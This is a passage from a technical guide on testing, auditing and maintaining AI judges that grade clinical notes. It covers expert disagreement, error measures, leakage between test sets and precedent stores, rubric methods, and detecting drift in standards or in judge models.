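*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a rule for accepting a judge. Three senior physicians in China checked whether 159 answers by an AI model met criteria, without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. The researchers then measured how well a competent person does at the judge's task by scoring each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding wherever those two disagreed.

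The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Macro-F1 counts both verdicts equally, however rare one is, so it is less sensitive than raw agreement to a lopsided set of verdicts, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains. The judge passes if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95 per cent interval around its score includes their average. With only three physicians, the lower quartile is close to the lowest score. The interval condition also becomes easier to meet as the test gets smaller, because the interval widens. A stricter rule would require the bottom of the interval to exceed a fixed minimum.

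### Error, missing context and real differences

Sometimes the reference verdict is wrong. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked older datasets of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights. The training portion of one dataset listed 3,549 cases in which the court had supposedly found no violation, but only 652 were correct. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never ruled on whether there was a violation. These labels didn't come from experts reading each case, but an expert who overlooks an omission also leaves a wrong verdict in the test set, and a judge that catches the omission is then marked wrong.

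Experts may also disagree because they lack information. In HealthBench, a separate group of physicians had marked which conversations were unclear or left out relevant context. Verdicts split in 28.0 per cent of those cases, compared with 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. Where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle the question, verdicts split in 13.4 per cent of cases, perhaps because physicians find it easy to agree that an answer should admit such uncertainty. But these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would probably remain even if every conversation were complete.

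The remaining possibility is that experts want different things, as when Dr Bello requires every note to say when the patient should come back. In HealthBench, the physician's identity explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so there was little sign of a split between strict and lenient graders. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians cut disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so excluding outliers is unlikely to help much. Some of the unexplained disagreement may come from physicians who would contradict themselves on a second reading. The study couldn't measure this because no physician graded the same case twice.

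Showing each expert the others' comments, as in the review of 60 notes, should reveal simple oversights. If an expert says her answer depends on a fact she doesn't have, such as the patient's age, the builder supplies it and asks again. If the experts have noticed the same things and know the same facts but still disagree, they probably hold different standards, and each should state the rule she is applying.

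### Majority vote, consensus or separate standards

A majority vote is quick, but it needs at least three experts. In HealthBench, 94.1 per cent of cases had only two, so most disagreements were ties. Voting works best when the question is clear and experts make occasional, unrelated mistakes. It works badly for omissions, because most readers may overlook the same gap. If Dr Costa alone notices the missing jaw pain, the other two doctors outvote her, and the reference verdict is that a dangerous note is acceptable. One report of a serious fault should therefore be enough to send the note back to all three.

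Discussion among experts can correct a mistaken verdict and clarify the standard. Namazov and colleagues wanted lawyers to judge whether passages extracted from a case supported the finding of a violation. Four legal experts labelled three court decisions separately, met to discuss their disagreements, and revised the guidelines. They repeated this in three more rounds, with four, two and three new decisions. Among other things, they had to agree on what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. A senior or confident expert may persuade the others without being right, so the builder should keep the verdicts each expert gave before the meeting.

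Only one expert assessed the 30 sets of passages used to test the judges. The highest kappa between a judge and that expert was 0.40, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be almost nil or quite good. Careful guidelines can't make up for such a small test, or show whether a second expert would have given the same verdicts.

When clinics' policies really differ, the builder should keep their standards separate. The judge then receives the rubric and precedents of the clinic that produced the note, and the builder tests it against that clinic's doctors. This test requires enough verdicts from each clinic. Pooling the clinics' verdicts would give a larger sample, but it would penalise the judge for correctly following one clinic's policy wherever another clinic's doctors disagreed.

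### An invented example: 1,000 outputs

A judge can look much safer than it is, even when it is tested against reliable verdicts. Suppose experts have read 1,000 notes and found a serious fault in 50. Judge A flags 30 of the faulty notes and 20 sound ones. Judge B flags 45 of the faulty notes and 75 sound ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 96% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.49 |
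| Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Serious faults accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Accepted notes with a serious fault | 20 of 950 (2.1%) | 5 of 880 (0.6%) |
| Notes flagged for a doctor to read | 50 | 120 |

Judge A agrees with the experts on 960 notes, or 96 per cent, but 930 of those are sound notes that it accepted. A judge that accepted every note would agree 95 per cent of the time. Judge A's kappa and macro-F1 scores are less impressive than its agreement rate, but they are still higher than those of Judge B, which misses a quarter as many serious faults. All three measures treat accepting a dangerous note as no worse than flagging a sound one.

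The choice between the judges depends on how the clinics weigh missed faults against false alarms. Judge B catches 15 more serious faults but also flags 55 more sound notes, about four for each extra fault. It is the better choice unless the clinics would rather miss a serious fault than have a doctor read that many sound notes. Reading the 70 extra notes would take a doctor seven hours, at six minutes a note.

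The builder should therefore report both the share of serious faults the judge misses and the share of accepted notes that contain one, which are easy to confuse. Judge A misses 40 per cent of the serious faults, but only 2.1 per cent of the notes it accepts contain one, because serious faults were rare.

### One in five accepted notes

Fox built a checker like those he had seen in strong development teams, with a detailed rubric, worked examples and possibly some fixed rules for comparing medical terms. It flagged a handful of notes and accepted the rest, but Fox reported that one in five of the accepted notes had a serious error, often an omission.

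This result is worrying, but it is hard to know how widely it applies. Fox's company sells evaluation, and he has published no protocol for the test. He doesn't say how many notes the checker accepted, who decided which errors were serious, or whether that person knew the checker's verdict. If the figure means 10 notes out of 50, the true rate could be between about 10 and 34 per cent.

It also doesn't fit easily with the large study Fox cites, in which about one note in 20 had an error that could seriously harm the patient. If the checker accepted more than half the notes and a fifth of those had a serious error, then at least one note in ten had one. Fox may have used harder consultations than the study did, or a broader definition of "serious".

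His comparison of three judges, which favoured the one with retrieved expert decisions, has similar gaps. He gives no figures and doesn't say how many sound notes each judge flagged, so the better judge could just have flagged more notes overall, like Judge B. He also doesn't say whether the expert decisions and the groups of faults came from the notes used in the test. If they did, the winning judge had been given some of the answers.

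### Auditing accepted outputs

A clinic can measure this rate for its own judge by having experts read a random sample of the notes the judge accepted and count those with a serious fault.

Suppose the experts read n accepted notes and find no serious faults. If the true rate of faults is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

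(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 / n

Sixty clean notes therefore rule out a rate above 5 per cent, and 300 rule out a rate above 1 per cent. If the experts find one fault, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3 / n. A sample of 60 from Judge A's 950 accepted notes would miss all 20 faulty ones about 27 per cent of the time.

Reading 300 notes at six minutes each takes 30 hours, and even then a bound of 1 per cent may not be reassuring, because 1 per cent of 950 notes is nine or ten. A judge that caught 30 serious faults and missed nine would have missed nearly a quarter of them. The clinic needs a separate sample for conditions where an error could kill or blind someone, since 300 ordinary notes may include only a few patients with these conditions.

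The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every fault. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 / n. Mixing in notes with a deliberately deleted fact, as when collecting verdicts, shows roughly how many faults they miss. Experts may read less carefully if they know the judge accepted a note, so it helps to hide its verdicts and include notes it rejected. Neither kind of added note counts towards n.

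The experts should also grade the severity of each fault, because a simple count of losses treats them all alike. Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The new experts rated about 3 per cent of it catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and about another 26 per cent bad and unfit for use. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's work. In 23 per cent of cases, they thought GPT-5's work was better.

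The builder can combine the grades into one score, for example by counting a dangerous omission as 20 minor faults, if the doctors accept that ratio. But a low total could still include a dangerous omission, so the clinic should also report the number of faults at each level and set a separate limit for the most serious faults.

### Keeping the test out of the store

A judge that retrieves precedents can do well on a test by looking up the answers. If the precedents include the test notes, the search will return each note with the doctor's verdict attached.

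The builder should remove near-copies of the test notes from the store as well as the notes themselves, because near-copies also reveal the answer. The store may contain an earlier draft of a test note, another system's note of the same consultation, or the record of a follow-up visit in which the doctor repeats the history. The builder should keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split, then search the store for each test note and inspect the closest matches by hand.

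Zubaer and colleagues used a similar check for a different kind of leak, which was whether AI systems had memorised the model solutions to 81 German public law cases. The researchers keep these solutions private. For each AI-written essay, they measured the longest run of words it shared with the solution to its own case, and compared that with the longest runs it shared with solutions to four other cases. They found no sign of memorisation. A builder can look for unusually long runs of words shared by a test note and a precedent. Runs that appear in many notes are probably the clinic's standard phrases.

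When verdicts are scarce, the builder can hold out one case at a time. Namazov and colleagues gave the judge four assessed documents as examples and asked it about a fifth, then rotated which one they held out. This keeps the judge from seeing the verdict on the document it is being tested on, but it doesn't protect against a rubric written after reading all five. Builders who revise criteria or instructions to fix mistakes on the test notes need fresh notes for the final test, as Google's researchers do for the grader they adjusted to match physicians' scores.

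The test notes should also be later than everything in the store, because in use the judge always evaluates notes written after its precedents. If the builder splits a year's notes at random, the judge can use precedents from June to evaluate notes from May, and both sides of the split contain notes from the same versions of the note-writing system. A fairer test closes the store at the end of June and uses notes from July, with no corrections from July added during the test. If the judge does much worse on July's notes than on a random split, the random split probably overstated how well the judge performs. July's notes could also just be harder, which the builder can check by running a judge without precedents on both sets.

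### Five ways to use a rubric

Testing against experts can also show whether a more elaborate judge is worth building. At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of getting a model to grade with a rubric:

- *Single rubric.* The model receives the experts' rubric unchanged and gives a score in one step.
- *Rewritten rubric.* A model first rewrites the rubric with more detail, examples and instructions.
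- *One item at a time.* The model checks each required item separately, and a program adds up the results.
- *Weighted sub-criteria.* A model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights using invented examples.
- *Automatic tuning.* A program called DSPy searches for a better prompt, also using invented examples.

The researchers tested these methods on school essays, AI models' answers to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table shows the average gap between the scores and the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. The figures are averages across five models, calculated from the published results.

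| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| One item at a time | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Automatic tuning | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the smallest average error on three of the four tasks. In biology, checking one item at a time did better overall, but only because it helped the three smaller models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were more accurate with the whole rubric. Dev and colleagues suspect that automatic tuning fitted the prompts too closely to the invented examples. If so, that would support Fox's preference for real outputs.

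*RubricsTree* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It splits the assessment of health advice into yes-or-no questions, and its kappa with a panel of six experts was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a judge that scored answers against general principles. The two results may be compatible, because RubricsTree replaced vague principles with specific questions, while RAND's researchers had a model split up rubrics that experts could already use. Splitting a rubric may help when it makes the standard clearer and do harm when it only adds steps.

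RAND's comparison has several limits. The researchers tested whether each method differed significantly from weaker graders, but not whether the five methods differed from one another. They used older models, none of which reason at length before answering. The expert scores were mostly averages, which hide disagreement, and an average error doesn't show how many serious faults a judge misses. None of the five methods used retrieved precedents or experts' comments, so the results are not evidence against either. The results do support starting with the experts' rubric as written and adding another component only if it improves results on held-out expert verdicts.

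The researchers also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no expertise in the subject. On the essays, its average error was 13.4 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for three administrative assistants. On the biology answers, its average error was 12.0 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent for three research assistants. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, only the gap on the essays remained significant. The comparison is tentative because it involved so few people, but it gives clinics little reason to save money by having non-experts audit the judge.

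### When experts can't assess the work

All of these checks assume that an expert can recognise a good output, which may become less true as AI systems improve. In GDPval, both the experts and the automatic grader agreed most about work by weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that such work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. Some of this agreement may also be due to chance, because graders who nearly always prefer the human's work will nearly always agree. The grader, which was built on GPT-5, did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output.

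Two good pieces of work are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, even for someone who understands both perfectly, so lower agreement on strong work doesn't prove that the experts were unable to assess it. They did need a long time to check the work. They took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of AI work, on tasks that took a professional nearly seven hours. An expert with five minutes may go by how the work looks, and a judge trained on her verdicts will then learn to do the same.

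How much of the method still works depends on the task. A doctor can always check a note against the conversation it records, however capable the system that wrote it. But if the system also suggests a diagnosis that no doctor in the clinic would have considered, the doctors' agreement that it looks wrong is weak evidence that it is wrong. Storing their rejection as a precedent would teach the judge to reject the next such diagnosis too.

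Experts who can't judge a whole output can still check parts of it. A doctor who can't tell whether a diagnosis is right can check that the symptoms it relies on are in the transcript, that the cited guideline exists and applies to this patient, and that the proposed test is safe. The judge's builder can also plant known errors in similar outputs and count how many the experts and the judge find. If the experts find few, their acceptance of real outputs is weak evidence that those outputs are good. These checks can expose bad work, but an output can pass them and still give the wrong diagnosis.

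Later events sometimes provide an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a biopsy confirms a diagnosis that the doctors rejected, the builder should correct the stored verdict and record why it changed. But one good outcome can be luck, and the evidence will leave out patients whose diagnosis nobody followed up. If nobody can check the work and no outcome arrives in time, the judge should report that it has no basis for accepting the output, even if similar-looking outputs have passed before.

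## Telling a changed standard from noise, a changed judge or a changed system

A judge that tested well in June may start rejecting more notes in October. The reason could be a *change of standard*, a lasting change in what experts accept, which has reached the judge through new precedents or a revised rubric. It could also be random variation in the experts' ratings, a change in the judge, or a change in the note-writing system. A builder who picks the wrong explanation might withdraw a good system or teach the judge to accept a fault.

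*Anchor items* help to separate these causes. They are unchanged items, such as old notes, that experts or the judge rate again at intervals. Because the item is the same each time, any difference in its rating comes from the rater.

| Cause | When experts re-rate the anchors | When the judge rescores them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' standard changed | Ratings move mostly one way and stay there | No change until somebody updates the judge | Decide whether to adopt the new standard |
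| Experts' ratings vary at random | Ratings move both ways | No change | Collect more ratings and leave the judge alone |
| Judge changed | No consistent movement | Scores change | Restore the old judge or recalibrate the new one |
| System changed | No consistent movement | No change | Find out what changed in the system |

A change in the patients looks like a change in the system, because both affect only new notes. The builder can tell them apart by running the previous version of the system on recent consultations.

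### Rating the same research idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, with a median gap of a little over three weeks. Each time, a researcher rated six ideas written by an AI system and one taken from a published paper close to her field. Nobody told the researchers that the human-written idea was the same both times. All the ideas had the same format and appeared in random order. The researchers scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

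The AI system had written 100 ideas for each researcher, and a judge chose which six she saw. For the first wave, the judge weighted the eight qualities as the team thought best. The team then fitted the judge to the first-wave ratings and had it choose six ideas from the same 100 for the second wave. Some ideas appeared in both waves.

The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, which looks like an improvement in the judge's choices. But the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points, so the corrected change is

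change in AI ideas − change in unchanged idea = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

When Zhang and colleagues counted just the AI ideas that appeared in only one of the two waves, a gain of 0.57 shrank to 0.12, which could easily be chance. They conclude that researchers' standards drift and that fitting a judge to one set of ratings brings only temporary gains.

### Drift or unreliable ratings?

The evidence for drift is weak. If nothing had changed, a difference of 0.44 points or more would occur about 12 per cent of the time (P = 0.121). An earlier version of the paper reported a rise of 0.61 points (P = 0.005) among 57 researchers, after the team excluded three for extreme inconsistency. The revised version keeps everyone in the main analysis and compares eight ways of handling outliers, only one of which gives a P value below 0.05.

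The evidence that individual ratings are unreliable is much stronger. The *intraclass correlation* measures how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences rather than changes between occasions. It would be 1 if everybody repeated their first score. For the unchanged idea it was 0.586, so about two-fifths of the variation came from the change of occasion.

The *minimal detectable change* expresses the same problem in points. It is the smallest difference between two ratings by one person that would be unusual if only random error were at work. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points, and both ratings contain error, so the calculation is

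1.96 × √2 × 1.585 = 4.4 points

A researcher who gave the idea 4 out of 10 in the first wave and 8 in the second may not have changed her standard.

Random errors partly cancel in an average, so for the average of 63 people the threshold falls to 4.4 / √63, or about 0.55 points. The observed rise of 0.44 is still below it. The team also had a separate group of 24 researchers rate all seven ideas twice, to see whether familiarity with the survey raises scores. Their scores rose by 0.13 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Any drift in standards should have affected this group too, so the small rise is some evidence against drift, although the interval includes 0.44. With only two waves of ratings, the team also can't tell whether a change lasts.

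The study still gives good reason not to trust a single round of ratings, because a judge fitted to one round also learns its random errors. But it doesn't settle whether the fitted judge chose better ideas. The interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the ideas could have improved by almost half a point. Part of this uncertainty comes from the correction, which subtracted from each researcher's result the change in their rating of a single unchanged idea. Using several of these anchors per person would make the correction more precise. Anchors should also resemble the outputs being tested, because the correction assumes that researchers shift equally on every kind of idea. In this study, the anchors came from published papers and scored well above the AI ideas.

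#### Did the researchers' priorities change?

Zhang and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much weight the researchers gave to each quality. Applicability and clarity counted most, and no weight changed significantly between the waves. The lowest P value, after correction for eight tests, was 0.071, so modest changes remain possible. If weights tend to be more stable than overall scores, a builder could correct a judge for general leniency or harshness without relearning the weights.

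Before rating anything, the researchers said how important each of the eight qualities was to them. These stated weights, combined with each researcher's ratings of the qualities, predicted her overall score well. This may not contradict the result for the business students, whose written rules reproduced their own grades badly. Each researcher gave all her ratings of an idea in one sitting, and somebody who likes an idea may rate it higher on every quality, in which case almost any set of weights would predict her overall score. A stricter test would apply her stated weights to somebody else's ratings of the eight qualities.

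Repeated judgements can also differ systematically even when the standard has not changed. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then do it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Both sets of labels followed much the same sequence, but one was shifted by a step. The study covers only one reader and unusual texts, but a doctor who reviews a note twice might likewise object to the same line and name a different fault each time, so it is useful to compare the verdict, the marked passage and the named fault separately.

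### Reading the direction of changed verdicts

When verdicts are accept or reject, the builder can count how many changed in each direction. Suppose Dr Ames regrades 40 anchor notes after six months and changes ten verdicts. If five went from reject to accept and five from accept to reject, she is inconsistent, but there is no sign that her standard has moved. If nine went from reject to accept and only one the other way, she has probably become more lenient. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2 per cent of the time. A split of seven to three or wider would occur about a third of the time, so seven to three is only weak evidence that her standard has moved.

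Her agreement with her earlier verdicts is 75 per cent in each of these cases, so a builder who reports only that figure can't distinguish noise from a change of standard.

The number of anchors needed depends on how small a change the builder needs to detect. If the ratings are as noisy as the Duke researchers' ratings, the builder would need about 40 repeated ratings for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of one point out of ten, and about 160 for half a point. Three doctors could provide enough ratings to detect the one-point shift by regrading 14 notes each. If all three become more lenient, the clinic's standard has probably changed. If only Dr Ames does, the builder should talk to her before changing the judge.

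### New versions of the judge

Model providers regularly replace the models that judges run on. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while a newer version of Amazon's Nova Lite scored them 125 points higher than the older one. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its scores fall sharply even if its pupils wrote as well as before.

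Newer judge models aren't reliably more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain between successive MiniMax releases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. It found steady gains in some model families and large swings in others, and the same update could have different effects under different judging methods.

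A change in the average is the easiest kind to repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change and recommend checking for the most serious first:

| What happened to the scores | Sign in the anchor scores | Response |
|---|---|---|
| They bunched together | More than half are identical, or sound and flawed items score almost alike | Don't use the new version |
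| Their order changed | The two versions rank items less alike than two runs of either version do | Score everything again with the new version, or keep the old one |
| They all moved up or down | The order holds, but more than 10 per cent of items cross the pass mark | Adjust the scores |

The new version of Mistral Small gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so somebody who read only the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. In all three model families, 37 to 59 per cent of the set selected as the best 30 per cent of proposals also changed with the new version. Two runs of the same version also select somewhat different sets, because judges' scores vary, but the new versions added 12 to 35 percentage points to that difference.

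Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap between them. A model wrote those facts, and they covered few of the flaws that reviewers had found, so expert-written material might still help. But a builder can't assume that a good reference document will make two versions interchangeable.

Their check takes about 200 calls to the judge, using anchors whose quality people have already assessed. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two other pairs of models. In one pair, GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, but 0.73 lower on a larger set of proposals. For Google's Gemma models, the shift was larger on the anchors (0.30) than on the proposals (0.11). A few dozen anchors can show that a judge has changed, but a builder should rescore a larger sample of ordinary outputs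 before deciding how much to adjust.

Adjusting a judge's scores can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Sunkavalli used 100 essays scored by people to correct a severe judge's average score. With a pass mark of 600, the share of essays the judge wrongly failed fell from 56 to 10 per cent, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1 to 16 per cent. For a clinic, a correction that lets more faulty notes through could be worse than no correction.

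### Finding the cause while notes arrive

A provider may change a model without telling its customers, in which case the first sign is a falling score. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li describes a way to decide whether the judge or the system is responsible while outputs keep arriving. It works like this:

1. Before monitoring starts, the builder sets aside anchors that people have scored and records the average gap between the judge's scores and theirs.
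2. A cheap judge scores every new output, and the main judge scores a sample of them. One statistical test watches these scores for a fall in quality.
3. After every few outputs, the main judge also rescores an anchor chosen at random. A second test watches the gap between its scores and the human ones.
4. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs after the quality test, the method blames the judge. If the quality test raises an alarm and the anchor test stays silent for that long, it blames the system.

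The anchors are old outputs with fixed human scores, so a worse system can't affect them. Only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human scores.

Both tests work like repeated bets. The anchor test starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has changed. For a bet that the judge has become harsher, each rescored anchor multiplies the stake by

1 + b × (usual gap − new gap) / 2

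where scores run from 0 to 1, each gap is the judge's score minus the human score, and b is the size of the bet, which the method sets from earlier results. Suppose the usual gap is zero, the judge now scores every anchor 0.2 below the human score, and b is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.1, and the stake passes 100 after 49 anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most one in 100. A judge that scores five qualities needs ten such bets, one in each direction for each quality, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 per cent.

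This limit holds however often someone checks the result. An ordinary significance test no longer protects against false alarms as intended when people repeat it after every new score. In Li's trials, a commonly used test of that kind raised false alarms in 75 per cent of runs in which nothing had changed.

The trials used AI answers that people had already rated. Each run had 1,200 answers, with any change starting at the 300th. The main judge scored 30 per cent of the answers and rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer. Once the quality test raised an alarm, the anchor test had up to 300 more answers in which to raise its own. The table shows the verdicts in 60 runs of each kind.

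| What had really happened | Blamed the judge | Blamed the system | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| Answers got worse | 2 | 41 | 17 |
| Judge received a stricter prompt | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt and worse answers | 53 | 7 | 0 |
| Judge moved to another model version | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt. On a second dataset, of summaries, it did so in every run, but it detected the change of version in only 50 of 60. The new version was more lenient and the quality test responds only to falling scores, so the method was unlikely to attribute the change to the system. This makes the perfect result for the version change in the table weaker evidence that the method works.

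When both tests raise alarms close together, the method is designed to attribute them to a changed judge, because a changed judge makes the quality scores unreliable. The system may also have got worse, so the builder needs to check it again after repairing the judge.

The method depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, it detected the version change in only four of 60 runs. When the researcher simulated a harsher judge, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the quality test triggered long before the anchor test. Even with 200 anchors, detecting the version change typically took about 500 answers, or ten days for a clinic that produces 50 notes a day. The full arrangement cost about 64 per cent as much as having the main judge score everything.

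The anchor test also pools all topics, so it could miss a judge that has changed only on notes about pregnancy. And it assumes that the human scores are still right, so a change in the doctors' standard can be identified only if experts re-rate the anchors. If doctors have changed their standard but nobody has updated the judge or the anchor scores, the gap stays the same and the test raises no alarm. If somebody then updates the judge to match the doctors, the gap moves and the test flags the judge as faulty, even though it is now correct.

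### A maintenance routine

A small group of clinics may not have 200 anchors or enough notes for continuous testing. It can still avoid most confusion by controlling when things change:

1. *Keep a set of anchor notes with their transcripts.* It should include sound notes, clumsy but safe ones, and several with dangerous omissions. The builder should keep them out of the precedent store and the judge's prompt, and mix them with new notes so that doctors don't recognise them.
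2. *Fix the judge's version.* The record should cover the model, prompt, rubric, reference documents and precedent store. A judge that retrieves precedents changes whenever a doctor adds one, even if the model stays the same, so the builder should save dated copies of the store.
3. *Date the standard.* Each version of the rubric needs a start date, a reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it. The same applies to a guideline revision that changes the correct verdict on an anchor. The old verdict stays on file with its dates.
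4. *Change one component at a time.* If the clinics install a new note-writing system and a new judge in the same week, nobody can say which one moved the scores. Where both have to change, the builder can run the old judge on the new system's notes and the new judge on the old system's notes.
5. *Rescore the anchors after every change to the judge, and have doctors re-rate some of them every few months.* In Sunkavalli's tests, comparing old and new scores for the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. The smallest, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. An average can hide a single dangerous change, so the builder should also read every anchor with a dangerous omission that the new judge accepts.
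6. *Rescore old outputs when the standard changes, and report both series.*

The old judge may no longer be available when the builder wants it. One provider withdrew a model partway through Sunkavalli's study, so the study has no scores from it for the second set of essays. Builders should score the same batch with both versions while the old one is still available. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the clinic can keep its own copy.

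To see why both series matter, suppose the clinics adopt Dr Bello's rule on 1 July, so that every note must say when the patient should come back. The builder scores both quarters' notes under both standards, with these invented results:

| Share of notes accepted | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Old standard | 88% | 91% |
| New standard | 74% | 82% |

The system improved by three points under the old standard and eight under the new one. A report that used the standard in force at the time would instead show a fall from 88 to 82 per cent, because the new rule alone lowered acceptance of the spring notes by 14 points. The spring figure under the new standard is useful for comparison, but it would be unfair to blame anyone for breaking a rule that didn't exist yet.

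When doctors' ratings have drifted without a formal decision, the builder can subtract the average change in the anchors' ratings from the change in the new notes' ratings, as Zhang, Wang and Chen did. This is worth doing only if there are enough anchors to measure the drift well. With one anchor per doctor, reporting the two changes side by side is more honest.

### When to follow the experts' new standard

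Anchors can show that doctors now accept notes they used to reject, but not whether the doctors are right to accept them. The judge should adopt the new standard if a new guideline or evidence explains the change, or if the doctors' work has changed in a way that makes the old requirement pointless. For example, doctors may stop rejecting notes that omit allergies because allergies now appear automatically at the top of every patient's record.

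They may also have stopped because they got used to AI-written notes that omit allergies, much as graders can relax a criterion within a single session. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which exposure to AI-generated material changed people's standards and beliefs. Their study can't test this explanation, because every researcher rated AI ideas. The unchanged human-written idea's rating might also have risen simply because the idea looked good beside weaker AI ideas.

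To find out, the clinics could ask doctors who don't use the system to grade the same anchors. If these doctors still reject the notes without allergies and the regular users accept them, exposure to the system is a likely cause, provided the two groups agreed before it arrived. The builder can also ask the regular users for their reasons. "The allergy list is in the record" is a reason about patient care, while "the notes never include that" only describes the system. A third check is to show the regular users a junior doctor's note with the same omission. A reviewer who rejects that note but accepts the AI's has lowered her expectations of the system rather than changed her view of what a safe note contains.

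Exposure to an AI system's outputs can also raise experts' expectations. If the system always lists six possible diagnoses, doctors may start to see a sensible list of two as inadequate. A judge that followed their new standard would reject concise notes that serve patients well.

The clinics can adopt a harmless change, such as greater tolerance of clumsy wording, once several doctors agree and the change has lasted through more than one round of anchors. Ratings alone shouldn't be enough to let the judge accept an omission it used to treat as dangerous. A named doctor should also approve that change on the basis of a guideline, patient outcomes or a change in how the clinic works. Until then, the judge should keep applying the old standard, and the builder should report how many more notes the judge would accept under the new one.
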